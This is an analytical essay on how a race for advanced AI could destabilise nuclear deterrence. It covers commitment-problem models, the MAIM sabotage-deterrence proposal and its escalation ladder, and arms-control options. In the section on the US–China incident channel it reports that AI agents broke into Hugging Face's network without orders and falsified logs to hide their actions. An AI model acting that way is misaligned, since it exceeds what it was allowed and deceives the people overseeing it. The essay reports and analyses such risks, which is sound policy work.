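One of his answers was that a rising state cannot make a binding promise not to exploit its future strength. It may mean the promise when it makes it, but no court or police force can enforce it once the state is strong. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*.

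In a simplified version of his model, two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. The declining state would win a war now with probability *p*₁ and in the second period with probability *p*₂. The winner takes the whole prize from then on, and fighting reduces the declining state's payoff by *c*. Its expected payoff from war now is therefore 2*p*₁ − *c*.

If the declining state keeps the peace, the most its rival can give it in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period the rival is strong and offers only enough to prevent a war, which is *p*₂ − *c*, or nothing if that is negative. Peace is therefore worth at most

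1 + max(0, *p*₂ − *c*).

The table assumes that the declining state would have a 70 per cent chance of winning now.

| Chance of winning later | Cost of war | Value of war now | Best possible peace | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1 | War |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | Peace |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | Peace |

War is wasteful even in the first row. If fighting also reduces the rising state's payoff by 0.1, that state can expect 0.5 from war. Both states would do better with a deal that gave the declining state 1.4 over the two periods and the rising state 0.6. But the rising state would have to hand over 0.4 of the declining state's 1.4 in the second period, when nothing could force it to.

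The declining state in this example fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. Fearon stresses that this state need not expect an invasion. Neither side is aggressive or mistaken about the other.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the shift in power has to be both large and fast. Suppose that war destroys a fraction *d* of what is at stake, and that both states care about the future almost as much as the present. In his version of Fearon's model, the declining state will fight if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than

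*d* / (1 − *d*).

If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a declining state gains by attacking when its chance of winning would otherwise fall by more than 25 percentage points, but if war would destroy half, no fall is large enough. A slow decline is also less dangerous than a sudden one, because the two states can adjust their bargain a little at a time. Powell found the same problem behind the fear of surprise attack. A state that waits gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which shifts power just as an arms build-up does.

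The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of the Russian army. Russia could have promised not to threaten Austria-Hungary's interests in the Balkans, but it could not have convinced anyone that it would keep the promise once its army had grown. Fearon does not think this fear caused the First World War on its own, since German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. The fear made them more willing to risk war.

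A rising state can reduce the danger by giving away some of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, a practice known as compensation. Sharing AI with China would follow the same logic.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) objected in *The Armed Peace* that this theory does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. The objection is especially strong for AI. Bombing data centres would destroy chips, but the engineers would still know how to train the models. Once the rival had rebuilt, the attacker would have to decide again whether to attack, and the rival would be more hostile than before.

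### What nuclear retaliation changes

If a state has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war now and a 10 per cent chance later, attacking now is worthwhile only if the losses from war are less than 0.4 of the prize's value. The losses from a nuclear war might be 50 times the prize's value, so the prospect of losing the prize would never justify starting one.

However, the model understates what the weaker state would get in the second period. Taken literally, it gives that state nothing, because the state would never choose a war in which it would lose 50. But if the leading state demanded everything, its rival's desperation or a miscalculation might start such a war anyway. This "balance of nerves" protects the weaker state even when fighting would be irrational.

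That protection disappears if the weaker state loses its deterrent, and it might then face conquest or the overthrow of its government. Let *L* be the harm this would do, and *q* the chance that it will happen if the state does not attack. War now makes sense if

*c* < 2*p*₁ − 1 + *q* × *L*.

Suppose that nuclear war would do 50 units of harm and subjugation 60. A government with a 70 per cent chance of winning would still have to be about 83 per cent sure of being subjugated before war made sense.

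Sabotage requires much less certainty. If it has a chance *e* of preventing the loss and costs *s* on average, it makes sense when

*e* × *q* × *L* > *s*.

If sabotage works half the time and the chance of subjugation is 20 per cent, the left side is 6. With a 5 per cent risk that sabotage leads to nuclear war, the right side is 2.5, so the government would go ahead. With a 15 per cent risk, the right side is 7.5, and it would hold back. These numbers are illustrative. Nuclear weapons can therefore deter a preventive war without deterring a cyberattack on a data centre.

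Analysts disagree about how likely a preventive war over AI is. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses Fearon's theory to argue that the risk is significant in the period before one state develops superintelligence. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider the probability low in absolute terms. They think war is more likely to come from a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than from a state trying to stop a rival from gaining one. This is plausible, because a state that already had AGI would know that the technology worked and might have better weapons, while a state that was behind would be risking war based on a forecast.

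### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that the temptation to sabotage could keep the peace. They call this idea *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction.

A state that built far superior AI would threaten its rivals, because it could dominate them if it kept control of the system, and the AI might harm everyone if the state lost control. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect rivals to disable any such project before it is finished. A government that knows this should not attempt one. They are most worried about fully automated AI research, because making research ten times faster would fit a decade of progress into a year.

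They describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, hacking employees' phones |
| Covert sabotage | Using insiders to corrupt training data, making chips fail more often, stealing models |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling a data centre's cooling or power supply, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or the power stations that supply them |
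| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. Training results are hard to predict even without interference, so developers might not know whether a rival had sabotaged a disappointing model.

MAIM can work only if each government knows what its rivals are building, is able to disable it, and convinces them that it would. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on what each step of the escalation ladder means, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a wider war. They also want data centres built far from cities, and large stocks of chips kept out of the hands of reckless governments and terrorists. They propose that states agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences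 in 1972. Inspectors would distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates two claims about MAIM that readers have often confused. The first is a prediction that China will sabotage an American project that threatens to disempower it, and that the United States will back down to avoid a world war. The second is that MAIM is desirable because it would make both countries develop AI slowly and safely. China might well attempt sabotage even if the United States did not back down, which would result in conflict without restraint.

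### Could MAIM hold?

A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but AI companies automate their research gradually, so there may be no obvious point at which ordinary development becomes a bid for dominance. The proposed ladder clarifies what a government might do in response much more than when it would act. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller adds that a precise red line lets a rival go right up to it, while a vague threat might keep the rival further away. Leaders also dislike committing themselves in advance, and both American and Russian leaders have recently failed to carry out threats.

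Saboteurs might also be unable to do enough damage. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND assessed MAIM in a commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). One of them later argued in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat of sabotage is not credible, because neither country could hit the necessary targets without using nuclear weapons.

If a government buried its data centre to protect its project, Hendrycks and colleagues argue, construction would take three to five times as long as for an ordinary one and the total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the data centre and adding more chips later would be difficult. Insiders and hackers could still reach it, and a rival could sabotage it during construction or threaten something else.

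This answer is convincing for a single underground site, but less so for a project spread over many sites. If a developer divided its computing power equally among 20 data centres, destroying one would remove only 5 per cent of it. Mueller points out that the American AI industry is already large, has a lot of spare capacity and belongs mostly to several private companies. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that AI development may become less centralised, and propose relying more on inspections if it does.

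Governments may also misjudge how far a rival has got. Suppose two governments each have a 5 per cent chance a year of wrongly concluding that the other is about to gain a decisive advantage. The chance that at least one makes this mistake within ten years is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95^20). Covert sabotage adds another source of error, because a developer may blame a rival for an ordinary technical failure.

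Inspections would reduce these mistakes, but a government has to agree to them. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium on AI development partly because nobody could verify it, yet MAIM depends on verifying much the same thing. They argue that MAIM differs because the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. This works only if the threat is credible before the inspections begin.

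The greatest danger is escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues hope to limit it by improving cyberattacks, so that governments have less need for bombing. But the victim could still retaliate, and Mueller points out that the threat of retaliation in kind may not deter a state that is losing the race. If both countries lose a year of progress, the country that was behind has given up something less valuable. To deter it, the leader would have to threaten something worse than damage to its AI, which increases the risk of a wider war.

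An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that AGI undermines deterrence altogether. If the first country to deploy it wins everything, each government has a reason to release an unsafe system before a rival does. This assumes that the winner's advantage would be almost unlimited, and the evidence on secure second strikes gives reason to doubt that. But governments that shared the assumption might still rush to deploy AGI.

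MAIM explains why states might sabotage one another better than it explains why we should expect stability. A follower would benefit even from an attack that only delayed the leader's project, since a seven-month delay would erase a seven-month lead.

### A game of mutual sabotage

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory to study these incentives for the United States and China. Root starts with a single round of the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. In this game, economic growth is highest if both countries cooperate, but in equilibrium they sabotage each other. Abraham, Kavner and Moon had already applied the same game to the race in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*.

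Suppose, for illustration, that each country gets a payoff of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country gains 1 by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both sabotage and get 1 each instead of 3.

Root then adds repeated rounds of play, the option of a pre-emptive strike and "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible. Each makes the competition worse. Repeated play usually discourages cheating because players can threaten to punish it later, but Fearon showed that this threat fails when one betrayal can eliminate the victim. A wonder weapon could make such a betrayal possible.

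Cooperation becomes possible in Root's last model, which includes dangers that build up over time and affect both countries, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI and systems that do not do what their developers intend. In the invented example, suppose each country's decision to sabotage adds danger that lowers both countries' payoffs by *r*. A country still gains 1 by sabotaging but now also loses *r*, so both will cooperate if *r* is greater than 1. If a wonder weapon raised the payoff for sabotaging alone from 4 to 10, *r* would have to be greater than 7 to make sabotaging alone unattractive.

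These results depend on treating each country as a single decision-maker. Real governments have to deal with the companies that own the technology, and a third state such as Russia could disrupt an agreement between the two. The single-round game also leaves out the main idea of MAIM, which is that a government threatens to sabotage a rival's project only if the rival tries to dominate it. The rival then needs time to change course. Whether states can make such a threat work depends on how well they can observe each other's projects.

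### Keeping a deterrent without attacking

A state that is falling behind and fears for its nuclear forces can try to protect them instead of attacking. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider what happens both if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact and if it does not.

If deterrence survives, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world, but it could still fight more successfully in places its rival would not risk nuclear war to defend. Goldstein and Salib think an America that lost the race could defend its own territory but might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. They expect the leader to start more conflicts of this kind, since the stronger side usually wins them. American experience in Vietnam and Afghanistan suggests that they overestimate how often the stronger side wins.

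If AGI threatens deterrence, they expect nuclear states to take dangerous steps to preserve it, whoever is ahead. The United States might give more people authority to launch, so that killing the president would not prevent retaliation. Other countries might build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone regularly sends a code to stop them. If officials had to send the code daily and had a one in 100,000 chance of failing each day, the risk of an accidental launch over ten years would be about 3.6 per cent.

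A weaker state could even threaten to detonate a hidden nuclear stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, in which smoke from the fires cools the climate and ruins harvests around the world. Missile defences could not prevent this because the weapons would not need to leave the country. But the threat is hard to believe because the state itself would be among the first victims.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon lists other ways to get round missile defences and better sensors. A state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory, leave weapons on the seabed or put them in distant orbits. If submarines were no longer safe in the oceans, the United States could put some in Lake Superior and Russia some in Lake Baikal. The table compares the main options.

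| Response | What it protects against | New danger |
|---|---|---|
| Build more missiles and launchers | Accurate strikes and missile defences | The rival builds more too |
| Disperse launchers, submarines and bombers | A surprise attack on bases | In a crisis it looks like preparation for war |
| Launch on warning | The destruction of silos | A false alarm |
| Let more commanders launch | Attacks on leaders and communications | An unauthorised launch |
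| Hide weapons in or near the rival's country | Missile defences | Discovery, theft or loss of control |

Building a larger arsenal is the slowest of these responses. If an attack could destroy 98 per cent of China's 620 usable warheads, about 12 would survive. An arsenal of 1,500 would leave about 30, but China would need years to build it. It could disperse launchers within days and might issue new launch orders within weeks. A government that expects to lose its deterrent within months may therefore have to rely on some of the riskiest measures. If it has several years, it can build submarines instead.

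Any measure that reliably preserves a state's ability to retaliate also weakens its case for preventive attack, because it makes the state less likely to be subjugated. But Fearon accepts that a race to build such protections would be expensive and could be dangerous.

### Acting on a false belief

The two-period model also shows how a false belief can start a war. Suppose that the declining state in the first example would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a later war but thinks it would have only 10 per cent. If war costs 0.1, the state attacks because it values attacking now at 1.3 and thinks peace could be worth only 1, when peace could actually have been worth 1.5.

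The leader may be unable to correct the mistake. If it says that its AI cannot find Chinese submarines, China has little reason to believe the claim, because the leader would say the same if the AI could find them. A leader with a real advantage also has trouble proving it, since revealing a new way into a rival's network would allow the rival to close it.

Something like this happened before Japan attacked Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win a war and refused to compromise, while Japan's chief of staff put its chances at about even if it attacked at once. Fearon points out that Japan could not explain this estimate without giving away its plans, and that Russia might not have believed the explanation anyway. Japan therefore could not use its advantage to get a peaceful settlement.

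AI companies make false beliefs about the military power AGI will bring more likely. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate this power, but he recognises that companies seeking investment have strong reasons to do so. A Chinese official might reasonably give weight to predictions of American dominance from the people building the technology.

In Fearon's view, a leader who came to believe that a disarming strike could work would probably not launch one outside a crisis, because few political goals would be worth the risk. He thinks the danger would be greater in a crisis, when each side might already fear that the other was about to strike. A false belief about AI could then be enough to turn a dispute over Taiwan into a nuclear war.

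### What Russia and China have said and done

Russian leaders have worried publicly about both an AI monopoly and the loss of their deterrent. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and that he did not want anyone to have a monopoly. Russia's published nuclear doctrine allows a nuclear response to attacks, including non-nuclear ones, on sites whose loss would disrupt its retaliation. An AI-assisted cyberattack on Russian command systems might qualify. Fearon also links Poseidon to America's 2002 withdrawal from the treaty limiting missile defences.

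Chinese military writing shows a similar concern with survival. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, discusses launch on warning, which China's new silos and satellites would make possible.

These are responses to the fear of losing deterrence, and they do not show that either government plans to attack American AI projects. In Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the proponents of MAIM predict that Xi or Putin would threaten sabotage if the United States approached a monopoly on superintelligence. This is an American prediction about how rational leaders would behave, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese or Russian leaders think.

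China also has reasons not to attack. Mueller suggests it may be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then copy the technology and use it more effectively. Chinese companies already learn a lot from American models, and sabotage would slow the work they are copying. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private company had built.

China could have more reason to attack first if American restrictions stopped it from copying American AI and made its leaders believe that they would never catch up. Taiwan would be an obvious target, because its factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. A blockade could slow American AI development without an attack on the United States. It would also cut off the chips that China still gets from Taiwan, but China would have less to lose as American export controls tightened.

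Russia already has less to lose from attacking first. It is unlikely to build superintelligence first, and it has no AI industry comparable to the American or Chinese one for a rival to damage in return. Its large nuclear arsenal could also discourage a more serious response.

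## Which agreements and unilateral steps could keep deterrence stable?

A state that fears losing its deterrent may automate its launch systems, sabotage its rival's data centres or attack early. Agreements could make these reactions less likely by limiting the weapons that cause the fear, or by helping governments tell an accident from an attack. As of December 2026, no treaty caps the number of nuclear weapons that the United States, Russia or China can deploy. Their agreements on military AI are short political statements that nobody can enforce.

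### After New START

The New START treaty, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also banned interference with the satellites that each country used to check on the other. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023. Much of the verification had therefore ended before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

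Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year. According to Fakti.bg's *US discusses nuclear arms treaty with Russia in Geneva* (2026), his condition was that the United States do the same and not upset the balance, in particular by expanding its missile defences. That condition would have been hard to reconcile with Golden Dome. Trump called the offer a good idea but never formally accepted it.

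The governments also disagree about who should join a new treaty. The United States wants to include China, whose arsenal has roughly tripled since 2020. China refuses because its arsenal is still much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Russia wants any deal to count British and French weapons. In October the Kremlin's spokesman described the lack of a treaty as extremely dangerous, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026).

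Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). They set no date for the dialogue and announced no talks on reducing arsenals.

### Pledges of human control

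The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision itself, but their statement did not cover the information on which a leader would base it. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea joined neither statement.

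Trump and Xi may have gone further in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the more general Chinese account, Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

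These pledges address the danger that faulty software will start a nuclear war. A state with no plans to automate gives up little by making them, which is probably why governments agreed to them first. Russia would give up more if it still relies on a system like Perimeter to retaliate after its leaders are dead. It might also prefer to keep its enemies uncertain.

Kimball (2026), director of the Arms Control Association, a US research and advocacy group, argues in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that human control is necessary but insufficient, because governments have no agreed definition of it. An officer who has 20 seconds to approve a computer's recommendation is technically in control. Kimball wants the major nuclear powers to make a formal, ideally binding, commitment, and their military officials to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, with independent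 audits. He cites a July 2026 appeal from Rome in which Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts urged governments to prevent the reckless integration of AI into nuclear operations.

Audits could catch careless uses of AI, but they would do less to reassure a rival. A foreign inspector could watch a missile crew turn its keys, but could not rule out that software had a hidden way to bypass the crew, or that an update would add one the next day. The pledges may be most useful inside each government, where officers who oppose automation can cite them.

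Kimball also suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI from taking actions that lead to nuclear escalation. For example, targeting software could block an attack on a nuclear site unless a senior commander separately approved it. The software would need data on which sites are nuclear, and China is unlikely to give the United States a list of its launcher garrisons. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of nuclear installations every January since 1992, under an agreement not to attack them, but the agreement covers facilities such as reactors and fuel plants. Armed forces could still program firebreaks for the nuclear sites they already know about.

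### The US–China incident channel

Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in September 2026. The talks left out American controls on chip exports, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Days later, Trump and Xi agreed to create the system and to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed both. But the White House gave no start date for the system and did not say which incidents it would cover, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

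The next exchange was due by November. In a speech that month, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share their methods of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen. It is unclear whether officials also held separate talks or whether the leaders' meeting replaced them.

The channel is meant for cases like the attack on Hugging Face, when AI agents break into a network without orders. If something similar happened to a Chinese power company, the Chinese government might think the United States was responsible. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents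 were serious enough to pass on. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a good precedent. Each country promised to tell the other at once if it detected unidentified objects or signs of interference with its warning systems that could create a risk of nuclear war. This required little trust, because each government could check the other's messages against its own sensor data.

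An AI incident would be harder to explain, because a government that had attacked deliberately could also call it an accident. A government's warning that its agents had attacked by accident would be more believable if it included the agents' access codes and a list of the computers they had entered, since these would help the victim remove the agents. But the government might not have this information if the agents had hidden their actions, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to do by falsifying logs.

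Both sides also have reasons to say little. A report could reveal how a model works or point to a flaw that the other side could exploit. The channel would also be useless if nobody answered. China declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that the relationship allows.

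### What can a rival check?

Limits on weapons need stronger verification than a warning channel does, because a state that cheats could gain a lasting advantage. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No instrument can similarly show what an AI model will do in a war.

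Most of the proposed limits apply to things that are easier to see than a model's behaviour, but each leaves something important hidden.

| Measure | Danger it would reduce | What a rival could check | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cyberattacks on NC3 | An intrusion that looks like the start of a first strike | Intruders found in its own networks | Intruders it misses, and what they plan to do |
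| Limits on missile defence | Interception of the few warheads that survive a first strike | Interceptor silos, radars and satellites | Software, and how fast factories could build more |
| Limits on tracking satellites | Exposure of mobile launchers | The number of satellites and their orbits | What analysts do with the images |
| Limits on training compute | A sudden, large AI lead | Big data centres and their electricity use | What the chips are calculating |
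| Sharing AI's benefits | Fear of permanent inferiority | Whether the benefits arrive | Whether they will continue |

Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control, partly because AI changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. In the meantime, governments could use confidence-building measures, such as the incident channel, which reduce risk through openness instead of agreed limits.

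### Leaving command systems alone

A ban on cyberattacks against NC3 would be hard to define. Because spying can look the same as sabotage, the ban would have to cover all intrusions, including those that governments use to watch for signs of an attack.

The ban would also have to define NC3. The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for connecting all its sensors and commanders lists integration with nuclear command as one of five priorities. If the ban protected every network that carried nuclear messages, a state could shield its conventional forces by sending a few nuclear messages over those forces' networks. China might reject the ban because it would want to attack American military satellites in a war over Taiwan. The United States might reject it because disabling Chinese or Russian command systems could limit the damage from a nuclear war.

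A narrower promise would cover only systems used solely for nuclear warning and launch orders. Governments could make such a promise easier to keep by moving nuclear traffic onto separate networks, though this would cost money and lose some of the protection of having many channels. Governments could also forbid their own AI agents to enter these systems, and keep records to show their rivals if something went wrong.

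### Missile defences and satellites

The 1972 treaty on missile defence eventually limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 100 interceptors each at a single site. Each side could count the other's interceptors by satellite. The United States withdrew in 2002. A new treaty would have to deal with the United States, Russia and China, whose arsenals differ greatly in size.

Suppose a first strike destroyed 95 per cent of the warheads on Russia's ballistic missiles and 95 per cent of China's usable warheads. About 80 Russian and 31 Chinese warheads would survive. The table shows how many would get through if each American interceptor had an 80 per cent chance of success, the United States spread its shots evenly and there were no decoys.

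| American interceptors | Russian warheads that get through | Chinese warheads that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 45 | 4 |
| 100 | 13 | fewer than 1 |
| 200 | 2 | almost none |

A limit of 100 would leave Russia with some retaliation even in this very bad case, but it could leave China with none, so China would want a much lower limit than Russia, or permission to build more missiles. The United States would object that it needs interceptors against North Korea. A ban on interceptors in orbit might be easier to agree, because existing American interceptors are on the ground and neither country has yet deployed an orbital shield. But both are already testing the technology, and Trump's order for a national shield would be hard to fulfil without it.

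Limits on tracking satellites face a different problem, because the same radar satellite can follow missile launchers, sea ice or floods. Anyone with a good telescope can count the satellites, but a telescope cannot show how well AI analyses their images. Limits would also reduce the United States' ability to find conventional missiles aimed at its ships and bases, and restrict the satellites China uses to find those ships.

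### Limits on training

Governments could cap the computing power that a developer uses to train one model. Large training runs are among the few parts of AI development that inspectors can measure physically. If the cap were 10²⁷ calculations and each chip performed 400 trillion useful calculations a second, a 90-day run at the cap would need about 320,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the run would draw about 450 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized power station produces.

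A cheat who spread the same run over three years would need only about 26,000 chips and 37 megawatts, and could hide it more easily among ordinary data centres. The cap would also become less effective as methods improved. If the computing needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a run at the cap in two years' time would match one that needs nine times the cap today. Inspectors would need access to the chips or their records to know whether a data centre was training a model or serving customers, and both countries could see this access as an opportunity for espionage.

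The choice of cap would determine which country gave up more. By one estimate, the United States has 16 times as much AI computing power as China. If the United States could use 16 units for a training run and China could use one, a cap of two would make the United States give up seven-eighths of its capacity, while China would give up nothing. If both countries instead cut their computing power by half, the ratio would stay at 16 to 1, so China would be agreeing to remain behind.

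### Sharing the benefits

A state that expects to gain from a rival's AI has less reason to sabotage it. But promises to share those gains face a commitment problem, because the leader would have to keep sharing even once it was strong enough to stop. The United States could easily cut off China's access to an American model over the internet. Chips in Chinese data centres would be much harder to take back, but China could also use them for weapons.

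The safest things to share are hard to take back and have little military use. If AI discovered a cancer drug or a better crop, the United States could give China the formula or the seeds and would be unable to take them back later. Such gifts would do a lot of good, but they would not calm a government that feared for its nuclear forces, so they would have to accompany limits on the weapons that caused the fear.

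Political support for sharing is weak. VOA reports that Trump does not want to share America's technological lead. China might also be reluctant to depend on American technology. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they could still buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own. Bessent has an interest in presenting American policy as a success, but it would make sense for China to build its own chips when Washington had just tightened its chip rules again.

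### Why a leader might accept limits

Limits on missile defences, tracking and training would mostly restrict the country that is ahead. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. A government that believes this will see little reason to restrain itself.

The United States faced a similar choice over missiles that could each carry several warheads to separate targets. It began deploying them in 1970, about five years before the Soviet Union. The two countries limited their missile launchers in 1972 but not the number of warheads on each missile, partly because the United States wanted to keep its advantage. The Soviet Union then put multiple warheads on its larger missiles, which threatened American silos. Henry Kissinger, who had led American policy on the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about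 a world in which both sides had these weapons.

A simple calculation shows why the expected length of the lead matters. Let *v* be the yearly value to the leader of having no limits while it is ahead, and *L* the number of years it expects to stay ahead. Suppose an agreement would last *T* years and would lower the yearly chance of a nuclear war by *x*, and that such a war would do harm *H*. The leader gains from the agreement if

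*T* × *x* × *H* > *L* × *v*.

As an illustration, if the agreement lasts ten years and lowers the chance of war by 0.1 percentage points a year, and the war would do 1,000 units of harm, the agreement is worth 10 units. If *v* is also 10, a leader that expects to stay ahead for seven months would give up only about 6 units and should accept, while one that expects to stay ahead for two years would give up 20 and should refuse. A government that expects AI research to widen its lead indefinitely will be the hardest to persuade.

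Several things could persuade the leading country to accept limits. Tests might show that its missile defences or sensors work badly, so that it would lose little by limiting them. In 1972 the United States gave up most of its planned missile defence after many officials and members of Congress had come to doubt that it was worth the money. Rivals' reactions could also frighten the leading country into a bargain. The United States might accept limits on orbital interceptors if Russia abandoned its nuclear weapon for use in orbit and China disclosed how many missiles it was building. A narrow escape from war might persuade both sides, as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 did. The next year the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests.

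### Steps that need no agreement

Some measures make a country safer whatever its rival does. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that no rival could gain much by attacking. The plan does not aim to win the race to AGI or to slow it down. Frelinger and Mueller drew the idea from changes that stabilised the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War.

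Resilience could mean keeping copies of important models in several places, spreading data centres over more of the power grid, and storing spare electrical transformers, which can take years to replace. These measures conflict with the proposal to deter bids for AI dominance by leaving data centres open to sabotage. Resilience is the better choice if sabotage is likely to escalate, but if an unchecked race is the greater danger, resilience would remove one of the few ways to slow it.

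States can also make their nuclear forces more resilient with better shelters, quieter submarines and communications that are harder to cut. They don't have to reveal exactly how these work, but deterrence requires their rivals to believe that enough weapons would survive an attack.

Governments can also slow their own decisions by abandoning plans for prompt nuclear retaliation, as Kimball urges. The United States could do this more easily than Russia, because its 400 silo-based missiles carry only about 23 per cent of its deployed warheads and its submarines at sea could still retaliate. A country with secure submarines needs protection from false alarms more than it needs the extra deterrence from launch on warning. Defenders of the policy argue that it discourages an attack on the silos, because the attacker cannot be sure of hitting the missiles before they are launched.

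Requiring two different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack also helps. If satellites and radars each independently gave a false alarm once every 1,000 days, both would do so on the same day about once in 2,700 years. If the same AI processed both sets of data, and 1 per cent of the false alarms came from an error that affected both, same-day false alarms would happen about once in 270 years. Using separate software for each sensor would preserve most of the protection.

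The most difficult unilateral step is restraint in counterforce. The United States could decide not to build orbital interceptors, a network to track launchers continuously, or very accurate low-yield warheads to destroy silos. Rivals would see some of this restraint. However, a president who could not limit the damage from a nuclear war might be less willing to risk one for Japan or Poland, and those allies might then build their own nuclear weapons. That danger is real, but better counterforce would reassure allies only until Russia and China adapted.

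### Can resilience look like preparation for war?

A country that expects to survive an attack may be more willing to start a war. In the 1970s some American analysts saw Soviet civil defence as evidence that Moscow thought it could fight and win a nuclear war. Chinese planners could see hardened American data centres the same way, especially if the United States was also building missile defences.

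Protecting computers from sabotage would do little to weaken deterrence, because it would not protect cities from nuclear retaliation. Suppose that an American attack on China would lead to nuclear retaliation causing 50 units of harm and sabotage of American AI causing two. If resilience cut the harm from sabotage by nine-tenths, the total would fall only from 52 to 50.2, so the United States would have almost as much reason not to attack. Shelters and missile defences are more threatening because they reduce the much larger harm from nuclear retaliation.

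This reply is weaker for conflicts that stay below the nuclear level. If the United States could sabotage Chinese data centres while its own were safe, China would lose its most proportionate way to respond. The weapons that Frelinger and Mueller want for countering a rival's AI could also help an attacker, and China would have trouble telling which purpose they served.

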